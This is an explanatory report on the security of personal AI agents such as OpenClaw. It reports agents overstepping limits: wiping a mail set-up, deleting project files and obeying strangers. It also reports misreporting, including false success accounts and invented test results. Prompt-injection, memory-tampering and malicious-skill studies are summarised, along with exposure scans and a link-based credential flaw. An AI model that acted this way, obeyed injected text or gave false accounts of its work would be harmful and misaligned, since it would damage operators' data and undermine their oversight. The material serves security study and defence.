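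Some of the calls in its API sample look like the work of personal agents, including one group of status checks during heartbeats and another that monitors e-mail for urgent business messages. On scales from 1 to 10, Claude rated the status checks 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, and the e-mail monitoring 7.5 and 1.7. Much of what agents do unattended may therefore be harmless, although average ratings can obscure a rare but serious mistake.

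The closest evidence on everyday use is what operators write about it. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 73,093 first-person Reddit posts about OpenClaw from January to April 2026. A language model identified each post's topic, what its writer cared about and whether the agent had provided it.

Cost was the subject of 13% of the posts. Fewer than 3% were about approval and human intervention, going by the proportions Ma and colleagues report. People said they had got what they wanted in 29% of posts about watching and managing the agent, compared with 68% of posts about how well the agent did its task.

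Operators complained mostly about when and where the agent asked for approval. One wanted an agent on a Mac Mini to stop asking permission for things they had already told it to do, and thought the requests meant the set-up was faulty. Another ran the agent on a machine without a screen, where the approval dialogs never appeared, and had to keep a browser window open to approve each step. Operators had less trouble with limits set in advance and records they could read later. Some kept extending the agent's access when things went well, and one was preparing to give it a phone number and a debit card.

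Reddit posts can't show how common any of this is. People with problems or impressive results may be more likely to post, one person may account for many posts, and the model made some errors in sorting them. The posts also don't show whether operators check less over time. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) argues that operators may come to rely on the agent's summaries and lose track of when to step in. That is plausible, given what programmers report, but nobody seems to have measured it.

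A laboratory study suggests when operators would most want an agent to ask before acting. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw for five everyday tasks with invented documents. After each task, they rated how much they would have wanted the agent to ask first. The average was 2.85 out of 5 for finding a date in a folder of files and 4.65 for sending an e-mail to a professor. Choosing which version of an assignment to submit had more at stake but averaged only 2.40, because the agent only gave advice and the student could check it.

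All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the e-mail without showing it to them first, even though most found the text adequate. One of them had told it to send the message and still expected it to pause. The students wanted a check only on one action that they couldn't undo, so their objection is compatible with the complaints on Reddit about too many requests. At least one Reddit user had already set up the agent to work unsupervised but send nothing without a person's approval.

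## Laboratory tests of personal agents

Requiring approval for everything an agent sends spares its operator some embarrassment and makes it harder for an attacker to steal data through the agent. The attacker needs an agent that can access private data, reads text the attacker wrote, and can send data out. Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025.

Data theft becomes much harder if an agent lacks any one of three things: private data, exposure to text written by strangers, or a way to send data out. An agent that reads strangers' e-mails and has access to the operator's secrets may still make bad decisions, but it cannot leak the secrets if it has no way to send them. An agent that browses the web and writes messages has nothing to leak if it holds no private data, and one that reads only the operator's own notes is not exposed to an attacker's text. An inbox assistant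 meets all three conditions from the start, because the mail is private, strangers write much of it, and the agent can reply. Almost any other tool that contacts the internet can also be used to send data out.

Prompt injection is possible because the operator's request and strangers' text share one context, and nothing in it reliably proves who has authority. Shapira and colleagues therefore call it a structural feature of such systems, not a bug that developers can fix. Developers can still train models to ignore most attacks.

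A malicious text stops affecting a chatbot without memory when the conversation ends, but its effect can last in an agent with persistent memory. The agent may save a false statement from the text, which later looks like something it learned from its operator. The harm may come weeks later, after an innocent request, with nothing on the screen to link it to the text. Shared memory also weakens the precaution of letting the agent read the web in one session and send mail only in another, because it can carry the attacker's text between sessions.

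### Six agents and twenty researchers

For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues gave twenty AI researchers access to six OpenClaw agents for two weeks in February 2026 and invited them to make the agents fail. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an e-mail account and its own virtual machine, separate from anyone's personal computer, and could run any command and rewrite its own instructions. The agents shared chat servers with their operators, other agents and people who had no authority over them.

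These agents needed frequent help during set-up, sometimes from a separate programming agent that repaired their machines, and they seldom acted unprompted. Most of the failures therefore followed messages from people and provide little evidence of what such agents would do on their own initiative.

The study describes eleven main cases and five more in which the agents resisted. Nearly all of the eleven are failures, although in one, two agents mostly helped each other download research papers. The last of the eleven took place after the two weeks ended.

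Several agents obeyed people who were not their operators. The two agents running on Claude listed, created and moved files for a researcher with no authority over them, as long as the request didn't look harmful. An agent called Ash gave another researcher a list of 124 e-mails, most of them unrelated to that person, and then the full text of nine. A fourth agent refused to give out a Social Security number from its operator's mail, but handed over the whole e-mail, which contained the number and bank details.

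OpenClaw's guidance is for gateways with one trusted operator each, and the researchers departed from it by letting outsiders talk to the agents. An operator who follows the guidance would avoid some of these failures. But anyone can write to an agent that has an e-mail address, so a private installation still has to handle messages from strangers.

The best-known case began when a researcher asked Ash to keep a made-up password secret and then to delete the e-mail that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting e-mail. It eventually proposed resetting its whole mail set-up, which it called a "nuclear" option. The researcher agreed, and agreed again when Ash asked a second time. Ash then wiped the set-up and lost access to its mail, and its operator had to reinstall the software by hand.

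Ash asked for confirmation before a drastic step, as a cautious agent should, but it asked the person who wanted the step instead of the operator who would face the consequences, so the confirmation could not protect the operator. A sensible assistant would also have suggested changing the password.

Ash then reported that the secret was gone, but its operator checked the mailbox on the mail provider's website and found the e-mail still there. The reset had disabled mail only on the agent's own machine. When the operator asked for a summary the next day, Ash published a post that presented the episode as a success. The study's discussion later refers to the deletion of the operator's "entire mail server", which overstates the damage, since the messages survived.

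The damage in the other cases ranged from trivial to serious:

- Two agents kept up a conversation for at least nine days. They used about 60,000 tokens, which would cost little more than a dollar even at the output price of Opus 5.5.
- A researcher posing as the operator got Ash to delete its memory and instruction files and to hand over administrative access. Ash had rejected the same impostor in an earlier conversation.
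- Another researcher gained lasting influence over Ash's rules. Ash then removed people from the chat server and tried to make other agents shut down. Unprompted, it also passed the tampered rules on to another agent.
- A researcher with a justified complaint about privacy pressed Ash into deleting part of its memory and agreeing to leave the server. After more than an hour the operator stepped in, and one message was enough to reverse the decision.

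The agents also refused to forge the sender of an e-mail, alter stored messages or pass disguised instructions to other agents. Two of them rejected a stranger's claim that an impostor had taken over their operator's accounts. Their reasoning was weak, though, because they checked the claim by asking whoever was using one of those accounts.

The researchers were looking for failures and didn't record every unsuccessful attempt, so the count of eleven cases against five doesn't give a failure rate. Several of them had tried to impersonate the operator before one succeeded. Shapira and colleagues aimed only to show that such failures exist, for which a single example is enough. Most of the worst failures involved agents running on Kimi K2.5, particularly Ash, but the researchers chose which agents to attack, so the study doesn't provide a comparison of the two models.

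### Tampering that outlasts the conversation

*Your Agent, Their Asset*, published in April 2026, provides rates. Wang and colleagues tampered separately with an OpenClaw agent's skills, identity files and long-term memory, the three parts of its persistent state. In most tests they altered the state in one session and made an ordinary-sounding request in a later one.

The researchers defined twelve harmful outcomes. Half were leaks, for example of a passport scan or a medical record, and half were actions that are hard to undo, such as refunding customers or permanently deleting e-mails. They tested each model on 88 cases, 12 without tampering and 76 with it, and repeated the full set five times. An attack counted as successful only if the agent acted without asking first, which they checked against outside evidence, such as the arrival of an e-mail. The researchers used only their own accounts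 and ran the payment service in test mode.

| Model | No tampering | Malicious skill | Identity files altered | Memory altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 55.4% | 33.1% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 57.7% | 63.1% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 71.5% | 75.4% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 88.5% | 85.4% | 89.2% |
| Average | 24.6% | 68.3% | 64.3% | 74.4% |

In one case, a false memory made mass refunds look like an established habit, and the agent issued them. In another, a false entry in the operator's profile led the agent to send login credentials to a stranger. In a third, a skill delivered the answer the operator wanted while deleting the agent's entire workspace in the background.

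Memory was the easiest part to alter. Depending on the model, the agents accepted between 87.5% and 100% of the false memory entries, compared with 65% to 96% of the changes to identity files. This makes sense because an agent that often refused to remember things would be a poor assistant.

A better model helped against malicious skills when the malicious part was written text. The attack success rate fell from 75% with Sonnet 4.5 to 3.3% with Opus 4.6. When the malicious part was a program, the rate was 100% with both models, because the agents ran the program without reading it. GPT-5.4 sometimes read the program first, and the rate with that model was 77%.

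These percentages describe what happens after an attacker has gained access. The researchers sent their instructions through Telegram, a channel that operators use to talk to their agents, and installed the malicious skills themselves. The percentages therefore don't measure how often a stranger's e-mail or web page could plant the same false memory. They may also be too low, because the researchers counted every request for confirmation as a successful defence, whereas many real operators would have approved the request.

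Wang and colleagues also tested several defences, but only on Sonnet 4.5, which was the most vulnerable to tampering. They added facts about risks to its memory, added safety rules to its instructions, or installed a skill with a checklist to complete before any consequential action.

| Defence | No tampering | Malicious skill | Identity files altered | Memory altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 88.5% | 85.4% | 89.2% |
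| Facts about risks in memory | 8.3% | 76.9% | 36.2% | 35.8% |
| Safety rules in instructions | 13.3% | 75.4% | 49.2% | 55.0% |
| Checklist installed but not loaded | 16.7% | 83.1% | 76.2% | 71.7% |
| Checklist loaded in every session | 1.7% | 63.8% | 9.2% | 17.5% |

The checklist worked well against false memories and identities, but only when the researchers loaded it at the start of each session. When it was only installed, the agent did not use it. None of the defences did much against hidden programs.

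Another defence was an instruction to the agent to show its operator any lasting change to its memory or identity files and wait for approval. This cut the share of malicious changes that got through from 87% to 5% on average. The share of legitimate changes that the agents wrote also fell, from 100% to between 0.5% and 13%, depending on the model. Wang and colleagues conclude that current models can't tell good updates from bad ones, and that protecting the files stops the agent from learning.

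That conclusion seems too strong. The agent had been told to wait for an answer, so most of the legitimate updates were probably postponed rather than lost. The real drawback is that every new fact brings another permission prompt. Whether the protection lasts depends on how carefully the operator reads a long series of mostly harmless requests, and the experiments on supervisors give little reason to expect careful reading.

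### The same model in different products

OpenClaw's success led several Chinese companies to offer their own versions. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw and five of these products on 205 cases covering the course of an attack, from first exploring a computer to stealing or destroying data.

The most common weakness was at the start of that sequence, where attempts to get an agent to map out accounts, machines and valuable files succeeded more than 65% of the time on average. These requests are hard to refuse because legitimate administrators make them too. Some products were weaker at other stages. With Tencent's QClaw, for example, 86% of attempts to obtain login credentials succeeded.

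The product made a large difference even when the model stayed the same. With Kimi K2.5, OpenClaw carried out 8% of the tests that involved spreading to other machines, while KimiClaw, Moonshot AI's hosted version, carried out 67%. The researchers attribute this to KimiClaw's tools and more permissive harness. The model also mattered. In OpenClaw, 20% of attempts to send data out succeeded with Kimi K2.5 and none with GPT-5.4-Mini.

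The individual percentages are imprecise because 205 cases in 13 categories leave only about 16 per category. The figures of 8% and 67% would fit one and eight successes out of twelve. The gap between them is still too wide to dismiss easily. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from 15 combinations of product and model. It found that no single defence was enough and that a product's protections need testing together with the model inside it. A model's good score in one product is therefore weak evidence about an agent assembled differently.

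### Hostile text and newer models

Later in the year, prompt injection worked much less often against some models. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex available on 17 July 2026. The company prepared 72 scenarios in which text from an outside source was meant to divert the agent, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused serious harm outside the laboratory, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

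| Model and setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Latest Claude models in bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

If the 0.09% covers the same three Claude models, it is two successes in 2,160 attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, there were 137 successes in 720 attempts. The Claude models without an automated check did better than GPT-5.6 Sol with one, so in this test the model mattered more than the setting.

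A result of zero doesn't prove that a model is immune. If all 720 attempts were independent, the true rate could still be as high as 0.4%, at 95% confidence. But the ten runs of each scenario have a lot in common, and if each set of ten counts as one attempt, the upper limit is about 4%. Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they were new to every model in the test. A determined attacker would tune them against the model that the victim uses.

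The comparison with OpenAI has limits too. Both agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, without the protections in the companies' own browser extensions. This probably matters most for GPT-5.6 Sol, which did worse on browser tasks. OpenAI also released a new version of its automatic review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

Auto mode did worse in another test that Anthropic reports. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions to test whether the automated check caught them. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. The two results are compatible because Apollo's attacks tested only the check, while Trajectory Labs' attacks also had to get past the model.

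### Harm from an innocent request

An agent can also cause harm when the user's request is innocent and every step looks acceptable. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a program that searches for such cases. It works out which tools can supply what other tools need, links them into long chains, and invents a situation in which an innocent request could lead to harm. The situation may include prompt injection, a misused tool or a lapse in human oversight.

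In one example, a user asked an agent to help with a disputed subscription and send a summary to the billing team. The agent collected the customer's address, purchases and payment details from several services and posted them to the team's channel, which an outside debt-collection company could also read.

Researchers at Meta simulated 30 services with 914 tools and tested each of four models in 250 scenarios. Harm occurred in 7.6% of the scenarios with Claude Opus 4.8, 18% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.6% with GLM-5.2.

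These rates are hard to interpret because the program adapted the user's follow-up messages until harm occurred or it ran out of turns, and a real user would not keep steering an agent towards an accident. Across all four models, 1.1% of the scenarios showed evidence of harm in the first exchange and 19.2% did by the end, though Jung and colleagues caution that this difference doesn't isolate the effect of the adapted messages.

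The rates also depend on whether one or both judges must find harm. Two models assessed every run, and the published figures count only cases in which both found harm. Counting cases in which either found harm would raise the rate from 19.6% to 50% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 7.6% to 28.4% for Opus 4.8. The ranking of the models is a little more reliable than the percentages, although each model had only one series of runs. Opus 4.8 also wrote the scenarios and simulated the services, which may have affected its result.

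### Are the early findings out of date?

Newer Claude models seem to be better at ignoring hostile text. Opus 4.6 ignored nearly all of the malicious instructions written into skills, and its successors ignored nearly all of Trajectory Labs' attacks, even in bypass mode. An operator who runs OpenClaw on one of the newest Claude models is probably much safer from a malicious web page than someone who used Sonnet 4.5 in early 2026. This is uncertain because Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code, not OpenClaw, and the comparison of OpenClaw-type products suggests that the harness can change the result a great deal.

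Some operators instead choose a cheaper model or run a small one at home. Almost a fifth of the attacks succeeded even against GPT-5.6 Sol when it had full access. A newer model also doesn't solve the problem of hidden programs unless it reads them before running them.

Other early failures had little to do with hostile web pages. Ash obeyed the wrong person, chose a drastic remedy and gave a false account of the result. Trajectory Labs did not test for these failures, and nobody seems to have repeated the February study with current models. *X-AgentRed* suggests that newer models still overlook who can read a message or what an action will affect, at least when somebody searches hard for situations that cause these mistakes.

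Who ran each test also matters. University researchers did most of the work on *Agents of Chaos* and *Your Agent, Their Asset*, though the second study also had authors at Tencent and ByteDance. The university researchers had no model to sell, but striking failures attract more attention than uneventful results. Anthropic paid for the test in which its own models performed almost perfectly, and published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default. Trajectory Labs didn't show Anthropic the scenarios beforehand, which removes one source of bias, but Anthropic still decided what to commission and publish. Meta left its own personal agent, Muse, out of its comparison.

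A Claude Opus model had the lowest rate of harm in both the universities' study and Meta's. Anthropic's result is more credible because tests with different sponsors agree with it. But another Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, did worst of all after Wang and colleagues tampered with its files.

### From a success rate to an everyday risk

A laboratory success rate is the chance of harm given an attack. An operator wants to know the chance of harm in a year of ordinary use, which also depends on how many attacks the agent meets. If each attack succeeds with probability p, and the attacks are independent, then the chance that at least one of n attacks succeeds is

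1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten attacks as good as those of Trajectory Labs, the chance of at least one success would be 88% at a success rate of 19.03%, 45% at 5.83% and 0.9% at 0.09%. These studies measure the success rate, p, for one set of attacks, but none measures the number of attacks, n. Real attackers may also be less skilled than professional testers, or they may know exactly which model their victim uses.

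According to *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, most studies examine particular attacks or single components, and few follow an agent through its whole life, even though an early change to its memory may matter months later. The longest trial described here lasted two weeks, and its participants were trying to cause trouble. Ordinary operators face fewer attackers but run their agents for longer, often with access to real money and mail, and some install malicious skills published by strangers.

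## Collected failures, exposed machines and malicious add-ons

When an agent damages somebody's files at home, the public usually learns of it only if that person writes about it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, where developers share code and users report faults. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the National Vulnerability Database (11), the US government's catalogue of software security flaws. Most of the agents were programming tools, led by Claude Code with 97 reports and OpenAI's Codex with 61.

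Of the 290 reports, 158 describe incidents with confirmed harm, 49 are exploits, in which somebody demonstrated a way to cause harm, and 83 describe weaknesses without any demonstrated effect. Zhong and colleagues left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They developed their categories by hand on 100 reports, then had an agent label all of them and reviewed its work.

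### What happened to the files

The figures on impact cover the 207 incidents and exploits. Each percentage leaves out reports that lacked the relevant information.

| Aspect | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| What the agent did | Overwrote or altered files 44%, deleted them 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Reach | Beyond the project 42% |
| The agent's reaction | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
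| When the user noticed | At once 83%, later 10%, not at all 8% |
| Recovery | Easy 31%, possible with a lot of work 29%, impossible in whole or in part 40% |

Harm beyond the project means the agent damaged or leaked something outside the folder it was working in. In one case, an agent installing an add-on corrupted a settings file and then deleted it, along with the login details it contained.

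The 42% figure counts both accidents and demonstrations, and people who demonstrate attacks have good reason to target secrets outside the project. If the reach was clear in all 207 cases, about 87 went beyond the project. If those 87 included all 49 exploits, only 24% of the actual incidents would have gone beyond it.

The 40% figure for lasting damage is probably too high for accidents overall, because someone who restores a file in ten seconds has little reason to post about it. The 83% figure for noticing at once is probably too high as well, because people who never notice a leak can't report it. The collection includes unnoticed leaks only because security researchers found them.

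The reports show that people often could not undo a problem even when they noticed it quickly. The agents' own accounts rarely helped either. In 79% of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, it either carried on or gave a false account, such as invented test results. Shapira and colleagues saw similar false accounts from their OpenClaw agents.

### Overlapping causes

Zhong and colleagues looked for causes in all 290 reports and often found more than one. The harness contributed to 218 failures, the model to 168 and the user's review of the agent's actions to 105.

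The model's most common failure was to do something the user had not wanted. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all of the project's code. In 56 reports, the model did not follow an explicit instruction. In 28 of these, the harness had dropped the instruction from the context when it shortened the record of a long session, so a better model would not have helped.

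The harness contributed to failures when its protections did not work or were too rigid. One user of the programming tool Cursor switched off its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Many harnesses also filter commands by their wording, but an agent can get around such a filter by using a different command with the same effect, even when no attacker is involved.

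In 80 reports, the agent had permission to act without asking. In 31, the user received an approval prompt that did not explain what the action would do. For example, a request to run a project's set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script to run.

The high count for the harness doesn't prove that harnesses cause most accidents. People who report a fault on GitHub are usually writing to the harness's developers, and many of the 83 weaknesses are probably gaps in its protections. It is also easy to say after an accident that the harness should have prevented it. Zhong and colleagues were also proposing their own solution, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them.

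Only 21 reports, or 7%, involved prompt injection, the subject of much of the laboratory work on personal agents. Ordinary mistakes are far more common in this collection. The true share of prompt injection may be higher, because users are much less likely to notice a stolen password than a folder emptied by mistake.

### Counting exposed installations

An operator who wants to reach an agent from anywhere can open OpenClaw's gateway to the internet, where strangers can find it too. Published counts of "exposed" installations range from about 900 to more than 600,000, partly because the word has several meanings. An exposed installation may be visible (a scanner can recognise it from outside), unprotected (anyone who finds it can use it) or exploitable (it runs a version with a known flaw that lets an attacker in).

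The lowest of these counts comes from a scan by the X user fmdz, reported in The Decoder's *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) and Moltbook let attackers walk through the front door*. Larger counts followed in Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* and in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, by Cruz of the security company Bitsight. Another company, SecurityScorecard, supplied the figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* and Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026). Mynavi News' *数千のOpenClawインスタンスがアクセス可能、設定の確認を* (2026) reports a search on Shodan, a search engine for connected devices. Later figures from Censys appear in CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) and ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI* (2026), a summary of an Axios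 article.

| Date in 2026 | Origin of the count | Installations | What "exposed" meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | fmdz | 954 | Visible, many of them unprotected |
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Visible, most with an access code |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight | Over 30,000 | Visible at any time in the period |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 | Visible, 12,812 of them exploitable |
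| Reported 12 February | SecurityScorecard | Over 135,000 | Visible |
| Reported 12 February | Shodan search | 4,765 | Visible |
| 31 March | Censys data | 63,070 | Visible and responding that day |
| Reported 13 October | Censys data | Over 54,000 | Visible control panels |

The first count changed as others repeated it. According to The Decoder, many of the 954 installations did not require authentication, such as a password or access code. Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* describes nearly a thousand installations, all without authentication. "All" is probably wrong, because Breached.company found more than 1,100 in its own early search, and many of those did require authentication. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly saw hundreds online and examined some by hand. He is quoted in *Deploying Moltbot (Formerly Clawdbot)* (2026) as saying that eight were completely open and the rest had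 varying levels of protection.

An access code does not guarantee safety, though. Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted a single letter as a password. Some operators also placed another program in front of the gateway to relay outside connections. The gateway then treated those connections as coming from its own machine and could let strangers in without a password.

Bitsight's count is cumulative, so an installation that ran for an afternoon counts as much as one that ran throughout. The number online at any one time was lower. But Bitsight checked only OpenClaw's default port (a numbered channel for network connections), so it would have missed installations on other ports.

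SecurityScorecard's figures are harder to reconcile. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 63% of the installations were vulnerable, but 12,812 is only 32% of the 40,214 installations. SecurityScorecard's own article, *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, gives 35.4%. The 63% may include less serious flaws, and the percentages may also come from different moments, since the company updated its data every 15 minutes. Even what counts as one installation is imprecise, because the 40,214 installations shared 28,663 internet addresses.

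Of the two counts reported on 12 February, one is 28 times the other. CyberDesserts explains that a Shodan search of this kind finds only machines whose response names the software, while SecurityScorecard and Censys also recognise the software by other features.

CyberDesserts compares SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000 with the 63,070 in Censys's data for 31 March and concludes that exposure fell by about 53% in six weeks. This is doubtful because the two companies scan differently. Censys's own figures rose from 21,639 in January to 63,070 in March, though the search terms changed. In October the figure was more than 54,000. Exposure evidently continued into October, but these numbers don't establish a trend.

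The highest count, 605,904, comes from a public list described by fanweixiao in *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*, which also promotes a service for running agents securely. It is nearly ten times the March figure, and to be credible it would need a good explanation of how the list handles duplicates and machines that have gone offline. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, reports more than 500,000 visible installations, over 30,000 with "material security risks" and over 15,000 that attackers could exploit directly. Listed together, these figures look like parts of one survey. If the 30,000 comes from Bitsight, it originally counted every installation the company had seen, with or without a password.

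These scans provide little information about someone who runs OpenClaw on a Mac Mini at home, since home routers normally block incoming connections. About half of the installations in the March count were on servers at three Chinese cloud companies, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Sources disagree about which connections OpenClaw accepts by default. According to Censys, it accepts only local connections unless the operator changes this, while Techzine, citing SecurityScorecard, reports that it listens on all networks. Cruz describes a set-up program that lets the operator choose, so the default may depend on the version and the method of installation.

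### What an intruder could reach

O'Reilly used an unprotected gateway to obtain keys for Anthropic's models, login details for Telegram and Slack, and months of private conversations. According to Kaspersky, he could also send messages in the operator's name and run commands with full control of the machine. He told Krebs on Security (2026) that an intruder could filter or change the agent's messages before the operator saw them. An operator who supervises the agent through those messages would have no reason to suspect anything.

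Attackers look for such machines. Cruz quotes the operators of a decoy server who saw the first probes within minutes, some from people who had clearly studied OpenClaw's code. The SANS Internet Storm Center logged only 52 requests on its decoy from 10 March to 13 April, including searches for other AI tools. The number of probes reported seems to depend on the decoy and on what its operators count as a probe.

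The number of operators who suffered a break-in is unknown. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed installations to earlier breaches, but this doesn't show that the intruders got in through OpenClaw. Any harm may have happened before the operator installed it.

### A flaw that also affected local installations

Blocking access to the gateway from the internet did not protect against the best-known flaw in OpenClaw's software, listed as CVE-2026-25253 in the public National Vulnerability Database. According to the entry, *CVE-2026-25253 Detail*, OpenClaw could take a gateway's address from a link, connect to it without asking and send it an access code. An attacker who had prepared the link received the code.

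The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* warned that the intruder could then switch off safety controls, including permission prompts, and run any command. The attack worked even when the gateway accepted only local connections, because the victim's own browser made the connection.

OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), a copy of the official record, gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, just below the 9.0 at which a flaw counts as critical. The score accounts for the fact that the victim had to do something, such as open a page, but not for how many attackers used the flaw.

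OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, released on 29 January. The official record followed on 1 February, so operators had three days to update before it appeared. But Techzine reports that most of the installations SecurityScorecard found were still running older versions. Scans could not count vulnerable installations that accepted only local connections, so the number of exploitable machines was probably higher than the 12,812 visible from outside.

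Counts of OpenClaw's flaws vary as much as the exposure counts. Kaspersky cites a late January audit that listed 512 flaws, eight of them critical. *ASTELD* reports more than 100 security notices and more than ten CVE numbers for the first five months after OpenClaw became popular. An audit may list every suspicious piece of code, while a CVE number stands for one recorded flaw, so neither total is a good measure of how dangerous the software is.

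### Malicious skills on ClawHub

An operator can also let an attacker in by installing a malicious skill. ClawHub is the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills, and in its early weeks almost nobody checked uploads. In early February, the security company Koi (2026) examined 2,857 skills there and found that 341 (11.9%) were malicious.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that 335 of the 341 skills tried to install Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs, by presenting it as software the skill required. The audit therefore mostly uncovered one campaign. A single attacker can upload hundreds of nearly identical skills, so the count is a poor measure of how many attackers there are or how likely a popular skill is to be malicious.

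By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, more than double its original count. The marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen to about 7.7%. If Koi's original count was complete, about 6% of the skills added since then were malicious.

Other audits counted different things:

- Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites a finding by Bitdefender that about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first weeks were malicious. Bitdefender may have analysed a different selection from Koi's.
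- Kaspersky mentions more than 230 malicious add-ons published between 27 January and 1 February, including some on GitHub.
- Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026) reports that Snyk, another security company, found 283 of 3,984 skills (7.1%) that exposed passwords or keys to the model. This was careless design and not necessarily an attack.
- CyberDesserts cites a broader figure from Snyk, a risk of prompt injection in 36% of skills. A skill can carry that risk without any bad intent on its author's part.

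The number of victims is even less certain. Kaspersky writes that users downloaded malicious skills thousands of times, but O'Reilly showed that ClawHub's download counter was unreliable. According to *OpenClaw’s 85,000 GitHub Stars Hide a Security Nightmare, Researchers Warn*, he published a test skill and inflated its counter to more than 4,000. In the first eight hours, the skill ran 16 times, in seven countries. Those runs still show that some people installed a stranger's skill because it seemed popular. Judging by the tests of Wang and colleagues, they could not have relied on their agents to warn them.

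The project first responded by adding a button for reporting suspicious skills, which Intelligibberish considered feeble in *341 Malicious Skills Found on ClawHub* (2026). The project then began working with VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. This should catch known malware, but may miss a skill that does damage through written instructions to the model. On 25 June, Fadilpašić's *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (2026) reported more malicious skills, including two that steal data from Macs. Nobody seems to have published a comparable audit of the whole marketplace in the second half of 2026, so the current share of malicious skills is unknown.

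### Why there is no accident rate

None of these collections gives the chance that an operator will have an accident in a year, or in an hour of use. That would require the number of accidents among a known group of operators and the time their agents ran:

accident rate = accidents ÷ hours of use

The total number of accidents is uncertain because the share that users report is unknown. The 158 incidents that Zhong and colleagues found would mean 1,580 accidents if users posted one in ten, or 1.58 million if they posted one in ten thousand. Both totals are conceivable because programming agents have millions of users.

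The hours of use are also unknown. Anyone can copy OpenClaw and run it without registering, and each installation keeps its transcripts on the operator's own machine. Scans miss installations that accept only local connections, and count others that somebody tried once and forgot. The 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about Codex don't show which is safer, because the hours of use are unknown for them too. Claude Code may have had more users, or users who complain more readily.

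Collections of posts overrepresent failures in some ways and underrepresent them in others, and nobody knows which effect is larger. People are more likely to post about a deleted home folder than about a month of well-sorted mail, so the collections contain many dramatic failures and hardly any uneventful use. But some victims are too embarrassed to write about an accident, and others never discover it.

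Security companies have a reason to publish alarming numbers because they sell scanning, monitoring or protection. That alone is no reason to dismiss their findings. Trend Micro, for example, independently confirmed that skills on ClawHub were distributing Atomic Stealer. Commercial interest is more likely to affect which number a company puts in the headline, such as the count of all visible installations instead of only the unprotected ones. Censys, which also sells its data, stated that most of the installations it saw required an access code.

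A catalogue that draws on many sources has the same limits. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) contains 487 records and sorts 451 of them by a list of ten risks from OWASP, a software-security non-profit. It warns against reading this index as an estimate of real-world risk. At least one record is a research demonstration, and the "rogue agents" category includes agents that attackers operate.

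Catalogues based on the news can also record a possible harm as an actual one. The OECD's *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary that describes data breaches and takeovers in several countries, but the explanation below it refers to researchers demonstrating that they could take over machines. A count of the monitor's entries would include this one as an incident, however many people it harmed.

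To calculate a rate, researchers would need a group of operators who recorded all their agents' sessions for months, including the uneventful ones.

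## Single cases: accidents and deliberate misuse

A single case can show the order of events, which totals leave out, though it can't show how often agents cause harm. Six questions make the cases comparable: what the operator asked for, what access the agent had, what went wrong, who noticed, what stopped it and what anyone could recover.

### Summer Yue's inbox

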